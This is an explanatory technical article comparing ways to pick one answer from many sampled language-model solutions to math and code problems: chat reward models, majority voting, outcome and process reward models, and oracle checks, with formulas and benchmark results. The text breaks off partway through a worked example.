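# Choosing among sampled math and code solutions: chat reward models compared with majority voting and correctness checks

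## What is being compared when one answer is picked from many?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. The same model can therefore solve a math problem correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. In repeated sampling, a model, the generator, attempts a problem many times, and a second procedure, the selector, chooses which attempt the user sees. The selector may be a reward model trained on people's preferences to score chatbot replies, a vote among the final answers, a reward model trained on checked solutions, or a test that the solution has to pass.

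Sampling more answers raises the chance that at least one is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems that the Codex model solves in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If attempts are independent, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Ten attempts raise the chance of solving the second problem to about 84%, and a hundred raise it to about 39% for the third. But a hundred attempts at the third problem produce only 0.5 correct programs on average. When there is a correct program, the other 99 are usually wrong, so a selection method has to identify it.

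*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, from precision, how often a selector can identify the correct samples once they exist. More sampling raises coverage almost automatically but doesn't make a correct solution easier to recognise, and a selector's accuracy can stop rising while coverage still climbs.

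### The selectors

Write $x$ for the problem, $y_1,\dots,y_N$ for the sampled solutions, $a_i$ for the final answer of $y_i$, and $g(y_i)$ for its correctness, 1 or 0. A scorer assigns each solution a number $r(x,y_i)$. Best-of-N keeps the solution with the highest number:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y_i} r(x,y_i)$$

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives an early description of sampling N summaries, scoring them with a reward model and taking the top one. This was an appealing alternative to reinforcement learning because it needs no further training of the generator. Other scores can replace the reward model's. Chen and colleagues tried the probability that Codex itself gave to each program. Choosing by average log-probability per token did better than picking at random, while choosing by the sum over all tokens, which penalises long programs, could do slightly worse.

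A majority vote ignores scores and counts final answers:

$$\hat{a}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_i=a]$$

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed majority voting for reasoning problems in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, and the method is also called "self-consistency". They hypothesized that correct derivations tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. The vote fails when the generator gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. The method also needs answers that a program can compare. Numbers are easy to compare, but two correct programs almost never match character for character, so a vote on code needs some other test of agreement, such as identical outputs on identical inputs.

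A weighted vote combines the two ideas by letting each sample count in proportion to its score:

$$\hat{a}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_i=a]\;r(x,y_i)$$

Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, used this formula with a score that estimates the probability that a solution reaches the right answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, added a last step that returns the highest-scoring solution among those that reach the winning answer, so that the user gets a whole derivation. The weights have to separate good solutions from bad. When Wang and colleagues weighted their self-consistency vote by the generator's own length-adjusted probabilities, the language model PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, against 74.4%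 for the plain vote. Those probabilities were about equal for nearly all the solutions.

The oracle knows $g$. It succeeds on a problem whenever $\max_i g(y_i)=1$, so its average score is exactly the coverage, which the code literature calls pass@k. Measuring coverage by drawing $k$ samples once per problem gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number $n$ (200 in their case), counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed

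$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ samples, picked from the $n$ without replacement, are all wrong. Chen and colleagues showed that estimating the success rate as $\hat{p}=c/n$ and plugging it into $1-(1-\hat{p})^k$ gives a biased result, too low on average. The curve bends downward, so when $\hat{p}$ is too low, it reduces the result more than an equally large error in the other direction raises it.

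### What the scores are scores of

A chat reward model starts from comparisons between replies. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced the assistant InstructGPT, hired labelers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and each ranking supplied 6 to 36 pairs. Training then takes a language model, removes the layer that predicts the next token, and puts in its place a small layer that outputs one number for the whole reply. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two such numbers into a probability that the labeler prefers reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$:

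$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability for the reply the labeler in fact preferred:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the two replies score the same, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred reply scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss.

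The loss depends only on the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged, so no particular value means "correct" and zero has no special meaning. Such a shift doesn't affect best-of-N, which picks the highest score, but it can change the result of a weighted vote, as the worked example will show.

Each preference label used to train a chat reward model records which of two replies a labeler liked better, for whatever mix of reasons. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Labelers still pick a winner when both solutions are wrong or both are right. The reward model can therefore learn about correctness only as one of several reasons why people, or the models that now do much of the labelling, prefer one text to another.

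Outcome reward models learn from a different kind of label. The developer samples solutions to problems with known answers and marks each one $g=1$ or $g=0$ according to its final answer. The model outputs a probability $p$ of being correct, and training minimises the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}=-\big[g\log p+(1-g)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Each solution gets its label without being compared to another, and $p$ has an absolute meaning that a preference score lacks. Labeling takes little effort because nobody has to read the derivation, so a solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning and still count as a success.

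A process reward model needs a label for every step. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first step with a major mistake, then counted all earlier steps as correct and that step and all later ones as incorrect. The 1,560 annotated solutions yielded 9,856 step labels. At selection time, the model scores each step, and these scores must be combined into one number, for instance by taking their minimum, mean or product.

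These categories overlap slightly. One can train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) classes such a model as a Bradley-Terry preference model because of its loss. For picking solutions, the correctness label matters more than the loss, so the model belongs with the outcome reward models.

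### How much chat is in a chat reward model?

Four chat reward models recur in the selection experiments, and two of them have seen a good deal of math and code.

ArmoRM, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024), predicts ratings on 19 objectives such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network uses the prompt to set how much each objective counts towards the single final score. The code training data includes ratings for complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following and readability, but not for whether the program runs. The gating network was also trained on 80,000 pairs drawn from a collection of math solutions with human labels on each step, so ArmoRM has had some exposure to checked reasoning.

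In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models of that name, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, on about 82,000 preference pairs using the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Of these, 29,657 are math pairs and 8,193 are coding pairs from a synthetic collection named Magpie, together 46% of the set. For each prompt in these pairs, a language model wrote five responses and ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring response became the preferred reply and the lowest became the rejected one, without anyone checking whether the answers were correct. Skywork-Reward was therefore partly trained to reproduce ArmoRM's mistakes about math. Its successor, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), used 26 million curated pairs.

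Starling-RM comes from the project behind the early Starling chat models, which used a loss over full rankings of K replies. When K is 2, that loss reduces to Bradley-Terry. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward is by far the largest of the four, at 340 billion parameters. It learned to score responses from HelpSteer2, a small set of about 10,000 pairs in which people rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The correctness ratings are the raters' opinions, and the raters may not have worked the problems out.

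The four reward models are therefore "chat" models to different degrees. For all four, most of the training signal comes from a person or model judging a reply, without checking it against a known answer or a test.

### An oracle as a ceiling and a check in real use

Researchers use the oracle to measure how well a perfect selector would have done. For example, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 responses to each prompt and graded each one with the benchmark's own checker. They then plotted the average correctness of the reward model's pick and of the best available response as the number of samples rose from 1 to 32. The gap between the two curves measures how often the generator produced a correct response but the reward model failed to pick it.

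Whether a user can pick out a correct answer whenever one has been sampled depends on the task. In formal mathematics, a user can. Proofs written in the language Lean can be run through a program that mechanically accepts or rejects them, and a user can run it just as well as a researcher can. Code can often be checked only in part. Benchmarks grade programs with hidden tests, but a problem statement often includes a few public examples. One problem in Chen and colleagues' paper is to sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and it comes with three sample inputs and their outputs. A deployed system can run every candidate on those three and discard the ones that fail. The remaining programs may still be wrong, and even the hidden tests misgrade some programs. A programmer who uses autocomplete typically has no tests unless a model writes some.

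For an ordinary math problem, the oracle is useful only for measurement, since anyone who knows the answer doesn't need the samples. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that automatic checkers also need problems with reference solutions, while a learned reward model can score an attempt at a question nobody has answered yet.

### Eight samples of one problem

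Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, and a generator makes eight attempts. The scores are invented.

| Final answer | Samples | Scores | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 4 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 15 (correct) | 2 | 0.70, 0.60 | 1.30 |
| 9 (wrong) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 (wrong) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

One random sample is right with probability 2/8. The majority vote returns 12, with four votes. Best-of-8 returns 9 because the reward model overrated a single solution. The weighted vote returns 15, by 1.30 to 1.10, and the oracle also returns 15. With fewer samples, the oracle would sometimes miss the correct answer. For four samples, the pass@k formula gives a success probability of $1-\binom{6}{4}/\binom{8}{4}=1-15/70$, or about 0.79, while the biased shortcut would give 0.68.

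The scorer here does reasonably well on pairs, rating the correct solution higher in ten of the twelve possible pairings of a correct solution with an incorrect one. Best-of-8 still picks an incorrect solution, because it succeeds only when a correct solution outscores every incorrect one.

The weighted vote could easily have picked the wrong answer. Had the two correct solutions scored 0.50 and 0.40, their total of 0.90 would have been lower than the total for the answer 12. Adding 1 to all eight scores in the table also changes the result, even though it makes no difference under a Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the differences between scores. The totals become 5.10 for the answer 12 and 3.30 for the answer 15, so the wrong answer wins.

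A common remedy is to weight each sample by $e^{\beta r}$, so that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the result. But the result now depends on the scale of the rewards, which varies widely between reward models. With $\beta=1$ the eight samples give 12, with $\beta=4$ they give 15, and with $\beta=10$ they give 9. Small values of $\beta$ turn the weighted vote into a majority vote and large ones turn it into best-of-N. In the experiments of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, the average gap between the two replies in a pair was 4 to 10 points for a Skywork-Reward model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. With $\beta=1$, a 4-point gap makes one sample count about 55 times as much as another, and a 0.10-point gap makes it count 1.1 times as much. A "reward-weighted vote" can therefore be close to best-of-N in one paper and close to a majority vote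 in another.

### The share of the gap recovered

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across generators, since a strong generator makes every selector look good. A more useful figure sets the selector's gain over one random sample against the oracle's gain:

$$\text{share of the gap recovered}=\frac{A_{\text{selector}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

In an invented example, a model samples eight solutions to each of 100 problems. All eight are right on 20 problems and all eight are wrong on another 20. The other 60 problems have both right and wrong samples, with a third right on average. A random pick solves 20 + 60/3 = 40 problems on average, while an oracle, which picks a right sample whenever there is one, solves 80. The selectors can differ only on the 60 mixed problems. A majority vote that solves 52 problems recovers 12/40, or 30%, of the gap between random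 picking and the oracle. A chat reward model that solves 48 recovers 20%, and one that solves 36 recovers −10% because it does worse than random picking.

This figure needs to be reported with the number of samples. If a hundred samples raised coverage to 90 while the vote stayed at 52, the vote's share would drop to 24% even though it solved as many problems as before. The baseline can also change with how random the sampling is. Chen and colleagues found that a mid-sized Codex model did best with nearly deterministic sampling when it had one attempt, and with much more random sampling when it had a hundred. A random draw from a varied set of samples may therefore be less accurate than a single attempt at the generator's best setting, which makes every selector look slightly better by comparison.

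A version of Codex tuned further on correct functions solved 37.7% of the HumanEval programming problems with one sample. With a hundred samples per problem, an oracle that picks a correct program whenever there is one reached 77.5%, and picking the program with the highest average log-probability reached 44.5%. Log-probability therefore closed 17% of the gap between a single sample and the oracle. It requires no computation beyond the sampling itself and no training to judge code.

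## Can chat reward models tell a right solution from a wrong one?

Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to find out whether reward models score correct responses above incorrect ones. One part uses human votes, and the other uses correctness on five existing tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA (science) and IFEval (following exact instructions). Four language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, answered up to 500 prompts per test, 32 times per prompt. The tests' own checkers marked every response right or wrong.

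Frick and colleagues removed prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a generator's responses were correct, with some exceptions, leaving 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each. A typical remaining prompt has between 4 and 28 correct responses, so an oracle that sees all 32 always finds a correct one, and any failure with all 32 available is due to the selector. The filter also removes the hardest cases for a selector, where only one response among dozens is correct.

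### Pairs from the same generator

For the simplest measure, Frick and colleagues drew five pairs of one correct and one incorrect response from each set of 32 and measured how often the reward model scored the correct one higher. Random guessing would give 0.50. The table also lists a second measure, AUC, which is explained below.

| Scorer | MATH, pairwise | MBPP-Plus, pairwise | MATH, AUC | MBPP-Plus, AUC |
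|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| ArmoRM | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Starling-RM-34B | – | – | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Length only | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

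On math, all the reward models clearly beat guessing. They also rank correct solutions more reliably than they predict human preferences. On the benchmark's 16,038 human votes between chatbot replies, Athene-RM-70B agreed with the voter 67% of the time and ArmoRM 61%. On code, ArmoRM, Nemotron and the smaller Skywork model are close to guessing, and InternLM2-7B does worse. Size doesn't explain the ranking, since the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron scores lower than several models with 7 or 8 billion. Each pairwise figure rests on roughly 2,500 pairs, so gaps of one or two points mean little. Four of the benchmark's authors also worked on Athene, the model with the best average, though the correctness labels came from automatic checkers.

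General-purpose language models also had trouble judging code. When Frick and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the two responses directly, it chose the correct one in 86% of the MATH pairs but only 54% of the MBPP-Plus pairs. With different judging instructions, its accuracy on MATH fell to 63%.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The curve plots the share of correct responses accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted as the score threshold for acceptance varies. The invented scorer in the eight-sample example gave the correct response the higher score in ten of twelve pairs, so its AUC is 0.83. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports 87.9% pairwise accuracy and an AUC of 0.879 on the same data for a reward model built specifically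 for code.

Pairwise accuracy and AUC differ slightly in the table because Frick and colleagues pooled the prompts before computing AUC, after rescaling each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1. AUC therefore also compares correct answers to one problem with wrong answers to others, while a selector only chooses among attempts at a single problem. This makes pairwise accuracy closer to the selector's task, but both measures show the same main pattern, including OffsetBias's lead on code and InternLM2-7B's failure there.

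### Longer programs were more often wrong

The last row of the table is a baseline that always picks the longer response. On MATH it does no better than guessing. On MBPP-Plus it picks the correct program only 31% of the time, so the shorter program was usually the right one. Assuming few pairs tied on length, always picking the shorter program would be right about 69% of the time, more often than every reward model in the table except OffsetBias.

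The low code scores may partly reflect how Frick and colleagues collected the programs. Some generators had produced nearly identical programs on every attempt, so Frick and colleagues prompted them to "write comments clearly explaining each part of the code", which made the responses longer and more varied. The comments also gave chat reward models more prose to judge, and the labels these models learned from may well reward explanation, as ArmoRM's code ratings do. The same reward models might do better on code without comments.

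A preference for longer replies is a plausible cause of these errors, because people have it too, but it can't be the only cause. On coding prompts in the human-vote data, the length-only rule agreed with voters 61% of the time, about as often as ArmoRM. OffsetBias, the best model on code, was trained on data designed to counter known biases in evaluators. But when voters preferred the shorter of two replies, Nemotron-4-340B agreed with them 63% of the time, more often than any other reward model tested, and it still scored only 0.49 on MBPP-Plus.

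The programs may also be hard to judge by reading. Frick and colleagues put the standard MBPP test cases into the prompt as examples and graded the programs on the larger set of remaining tests. A program can therefore pass every example in the prompt but fail on an unusual input, and a scorer that only reads the code has to detect that flaw.

### From pairs to picks

Frick and colleagues also reduce each reward model's best-of-N curve to a single score for each test, which appears to be the highest point on the curve. The length-only rule scores 0.568 on MBPP-Plus, about the same as the reward models that were close to guessing, even though picking longer programs should make its results worse as samples are added. Its highest point would then be at a single sample, where there is nothing to choose.

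If that reading is right, the scores give a rough estimate of how much of the gap between a random sample and the oracle each model recovers. All the curves start at the accuracy of one random sample, so that accuracy can't be much higher than the lowest peak in the list, which is 0.349 for MATH and 0.559 for MBPP-Plus. The estimates below use these values as the random accuracy and 1 as the oracle's score at 32 samples. On MATH, Athene-RM-70B peaks at 0.607, which is about 40% of the gap, while ArmoRM, Nemotron and the smaller Skywork model recover 23% to 24%. On MBPP-Plus, OffsetBias recovers about 59%, Athene 43%, ArmoRM 10% and Nemotron 2%. The MATH shares would be somewhat higher if random accuracy were below 0.349.

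Those figures flatter the reward models, because a user doesn't know in advance how many samples will give the best result. A separate breakdown by generator compares the best score at any number of samples with the score at 32, averaged over all five tests:

| Reward model | Generator | Best score within 32 samples | Score at 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.633 | 0.605 |
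| OffsetBias-8B | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.620 | 0.592 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.565 | 0.485 |
| InternLM2-7B | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.565 | 0.462 |
| InternLM2-7B | Gemma-2-9B | 0.630 | 0.588 |

The best score can never be lower than the final one, so chance alone would produce a small difference. InternLM2-7B's loss of ten points on Claude 3 Haiku's responses is too large to be explained by chance. It lost less than half as much on Gemma's responses, so a reward model may handle one generator's mistakes better than another's. These scores are averages over five tests, three of which are neither math nor code, so they don't show how much accuracy was lost on math. A separate plot for the code test MBPP-Plus shows many of the curves falling as samples are added. Later sections explain why reward models can rank pairs fairly well and still pick badly.

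The study has no majority-voting baseline either. It shows that most chat reward models pick correct MATH solutions more often than chance, but not whether they do better than voting.

### Ranking wrong answers against a reference solution

Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*. To choose a reward model for building training data, they tested several on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. A small Llama model wrote one solution to each problem, and each reward model scored it alongside the dataset's reference solution. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a smaller relative of the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, scored a wrong solution above the reference in 3.11% of cases. On 4,919 problems from MetaMathQA, a collection of reworded GSM8K and MATH problems, the rate was 2.76%.

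The GSM8K rate looks better than it is because its denominator includes all 1,319 solutions, most of which were correct. Nemotron-70B scored 41 of the 274 wrong solutions, or 15%, above the reference. That is still a pairwise accuracy of 85%, far above the 63.2% average that *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports for the same reward model on the five tests of Preference Proxy Evaluations.

The reference test is easier partly because its problems are grade-school arithmetic. It also compares the reference with only one wrong solution, whereas in best-of-32 up to 31 wrong solutions could score higher than the correct ones. Finally, the reference and the wrong solution come from different writers, while in Frick and colleagues' pairs the same generator wrote both responses. Those responses tend to share a style, which leaves the reward model with fewer cues besides the content.

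A difference in style can also lower a reward model's result on this test. The original Skywork-Reward 27B scored 57% of the wrong solutions above the reference, but also 97% of the correct ones. It seems to have favored the generator's style of writing over the reference's, whether or not the answer was right. The test therefore measures both how well a reward model judges correctness and which style it favors, and both may have contributed to Nemotron-70B's good result. When a user selects among samples, the set contains no reference solution.

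### Does a high benchmark rank predict good selection?

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, has a similar weakness, because a reward model can score high on its math section by choosing solutions based on length or style. The correct solutions in that section are written by humans, and the incorrect ones come from a version of GPT-4 without preference training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407.

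Kim and colleagues checked how well various test designs predict what happens when someone actually optimises against a reward model. They took 14 reward models, including several process reward models, and had each pick from up to 1,024 solutions per problem on a 500-problem subset of MATH. They then measured each model's degree of over-optimisation as

$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

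Here $x$ measures how far selection has shifted the output from the generator's usual behaviour, and $k$ is the strongest selection tried. The curve $f$ is for the true reward, and $g$ is for the reward model under test. A $\gamma$ of 0 means the two curves coincide. $\gamma$ closely tracked the reward models' results in best-of-64 selection, on the same MATH problems and on 390 problems from Chinese college entrance exams. But computing $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 scores per reward model, so a benchmark that predicts it from fewer scores would be useful.

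Scores from the RewardBench design barely predicted $\gamma$. Kim and colleagues report $r^2$, the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that a straight-line fit to the benchmark scores accounts for. With true accuracy as the standard, it was 0.03 for one generator and 0.01 for the other. It rose to 0.82 and 0.60 when GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step and the wrong solutions came from randomly chosen models. The best design drew both correct and wrong solutions from various models and required each of three correct solutions to outscore all three wrong ones. It reached 0.94 and 0.84. These correlations cover only 14 reward models, and the benchmark used the same problems as the measurement of $\gamma$, which probably raised them. Even so, the gap between 0.03 and 0.94 is unlikely to be due to chance.

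Other work supports this. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine chat models and had people vote between the results. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce chat models that people ranked lower. That experiment concerns training, not selection, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* also compared 31 leading open reward models and found that those scoring over 90 on RewardBench did not consistently beat those scoring about 80 on seven newer benchmarks. One model in that comparison, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, scored 94.4 on RewardBench and 54.8 on the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, where guessing gives 50.

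*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is meant to fix some of these problems. In most categories, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The 183 math prompts come from real users, and the researchers checked every math example by hand. The benchmark has no code category. On math, the original Skywork-Reward models picked the correct response 70.5% (27B) and 62.8% (8B) of the time, and ArmoRM did so 66.1% of the time. With so few prompts, these scores are too close to rank the three models with confidence.

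Malik and colleagues report a strong correlation between their benchmark, RewardBench 2, and best-of-N results. However, it doesn't always agree with Preference Proxy Evaluations. QRM-Gemma-2-27B has the second-highest average on RewardBench 2 and gets 69.9% on its math prompts. The two benchmarks may disagree because RewardBench 2 takes its responses from 20 different models, while Frick and colleagues' 32 responses all come from one. Kim and colleagues found that variety made a benchmark more predictive, but none of their 16 designs compared fresh samples from a single model, which is what a selector has to do.

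### Newer reward models on the same tests

Reward models have improved substantially since 2024. On the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, the first-generation Skywork-Reward 8B averages 60.3%. Its successor in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, also with 8 billion parameters and the plain Bradley-Terry loss, averages 83.4%, and an experimental version trained on more data reaches 87.2%. The smallest V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 68.3%. The effect of drawing more samples has also changed. With one exception, on the science test GPQA, the new models' results kept improving as the number of samples rose to 32.

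These averages over five tests don't separate math from code, but other benchmarks give some idea of the split. On RewardBench 2's math prompts, the new 8B model scores 77.6%, against 62.8% for the old one. On JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs with one correct and one incorrect response, the new 8B model scores 89.3% on math and 78.6% on coding. The gap is wider for the smaller models in the series. The 3-billion-parameter model scores 87.5% on math but only 59.5% on coding, the same coding score as GPT-4o. The coding scores differ by multiples of about 2.4 points, which implies that there are only about 42 coding pairs.

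The newer chat reward models may be better at judging correctness partly because people checked the answers before labelling them, so the improvement doesn't show that ordinary preferences teach correctness. Annotators of the new data had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. In a comparison of labelling methods, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two replies raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points, while the full procedure, with tools and written guidelines, raised it by 3.2. Adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs brought almost no gain.

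Researchers still use the benchmark. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) includes it among its standard tests, and *GPRM* (2026) reports that a process reward model with 4 billion parameters scores 0.71 on MATH and 0.65 on MBPP-Plus. This model matches ArmoRM on math and scores well above it on code, though OffsetBias and Athene-RM-70B, both from 2024, score higher still on code.

Reward models are also weaker on code in broader tests. *Themis* (2026) compared many general and code-specific reward models and found that most did poorly on code such as changes from real software projects, which is unlike the contest problems that dominate their training data. Most also couldn't tell a program that was nearly right from one that was further off. Reward models trained for math did better than average at judging whether code works, but only on self-contained algorithmic problems.

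## On math, do chat reward models pick better than a majority vote?

In direct comparisons, chat reward models have sometimes beaten a majority vote over the sampled solutions' final answers, but more often they have tied with it or lost. Even a chat reward model that beats chance on MATH may not be worth running, because counting the final answers takes almost no extra work.

### A reward model that did worse than chance

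Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*. They tested their own reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, against the chat reward model Starling-RM-34B. Both reward models picked among solutions by Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small chat model that rarely solves competition problems. The table gives the percentage of MATH problems solved for each number of samples.

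| Selector | 2 samples | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.5 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| Majority vote | 12.1 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 16.8 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 6.5 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 14.3 | 16.2 | 17.1 | 17.3 |
| Oracle | 16.9 | 22.7 | 28.9 | 35.5 |

With 16 samples, the majority vote recovers 31% of the gap between a random choice and the oracle, Eurus-RM-7B recovers 33%, and Starling-RM-34B recovers −3%. These shares are approximate because the accuracy of a random choice, which should be the same for any number of samples, drifts from 11.5% to 8.5%. Starling-RM-34B's accuracy is below even 8.5%.

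The results with two samples are enough to estimate how often Starling-RM-34B chose wrongly. If a random choice is right 11.5% of the time and at least one of the two solutions is right on 16.9% of problems, both must be right on 2 × 11.5 − 16.9 = 6.1% of problems, which any selector would solve. Starling-RM-34B solved 6.5%, so when exactly one solution was right, it nearly always picked the wrong one. Using the average of the random row, 10.3%, gives a milder estimate, but the reward model still picked the right solution in only about a fifth of such cases, compared with half for a random choice. Unless the evaluation had a fault, the reward model's scores must have followed something that tended to accompany wrong answers, such as a style of formatting.

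On GSM8K, though, the same reward model beat the vote at every number of samples, by 56.5% to 52.8% with 16 samples. In Frick and colleagues' tests with other generators, it also ranked correct MATH solutions above wrong ones somewhat more often than chance. Its failure was therefore specific to one combination of generator and problems, and a user couldn't have predicted it from the reward model's general quality.

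Eurus-RM-7B had more relevant training. Its data included 340,000 general preference pairs, plus pairs of a correct and an incorrect attempt at math problems, about 49,000 from MATH and about 21,000 from GSM8K. Yuan and colleagues removed training problems that overlapped with the test problems, but the remaining ones still come from the same source as the test. Even so, the reward model's lead over the vote on MATH shrank from 2.4 points with four samples to 0.5 with 16. A vote needs several samples before the right answer can stand out by repetition, while a reward model can already choose between two.

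### Voting against reward models on MATH-500

*Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed comparison. They used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-14B to generate solutions to MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. They then selected solutions with two chat reward models, ArmoRM and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward, and two process reward models, Math-Shepherd and Skywork-o1-PRM. The paper calls the chat models "outcome reward models" because they give one score to a whole solution, although neither was trained mainly on checked answers.

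With ten samples per problem, best-of-N gained less than five points over majority voting for most generators. For Qwen2.5-3B, all four reward models did worse than the vote. The oracle scored far higher than every other method.

For their main experiment, Li and colleagues kept the two best models from their first experiment, Skywork-Reward and Skywork-o1-PRM, and raised the number of samples to 32. They used 500 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500, and 200 olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

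| Generator | Problems | One answer | Majority vote | Skywork-Reward (chat) | Skywork-o1-PRM (process) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 78 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 46 | 64 | 65 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | OlympiadBench | 24 | 31 | 31 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 85 | 91 | 91 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 38 | 57 | 47 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OlympiadBench | 11 | 16 | 18 | 23 |

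The chat reward model ties with the majority vote in three of the six rows and beats it in two, by about five problems on MATH and four on OlympiadBench. In the remaining row, Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the vote adds 19 points to the accuracy of a single answer and the chat reward model adds only 9. The process reward model beats the vote in five of the six rows.

For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, Skywork-Reward is behind the vote with ten samples and one point ahead with 32. The difference in sample count between the two experiments probably doesn't explain the reversal. When Li and colleagues varied the number of samples for this pair of models, the chat reward model was one point behind the vote with 16, three ahead with 32, two ahead with 64 and two behind with 128. Results also vary considerably when an experiment is repeated. Five runs of best-of-N with the process reward model on Qwen2.5-3B's MATH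 solutions gave accuracies from 61% to 70%. Given that spread, the one-point lead and the small deficit are both effectively ties. The ten-point loss on Llama's solutions is larger than the spread, so it is less likely to be due to chance, though that experiment would still be worth repeating.

### Easy problems and hard problems

Two methods can tie in overall accuracy yet differ widely on individual problems. Suppose a generator makes ten attempts at each of two problems. On the first, seven attempts are right and the three wrong answers all differ. On the second, two attempts are right and five give the same wrong answer. A majority vote gets the first problem right and the second wrong. Now suppose a reward model's top pick is right 85% of the time on problems like the first and 30% of the time on problems like the second.

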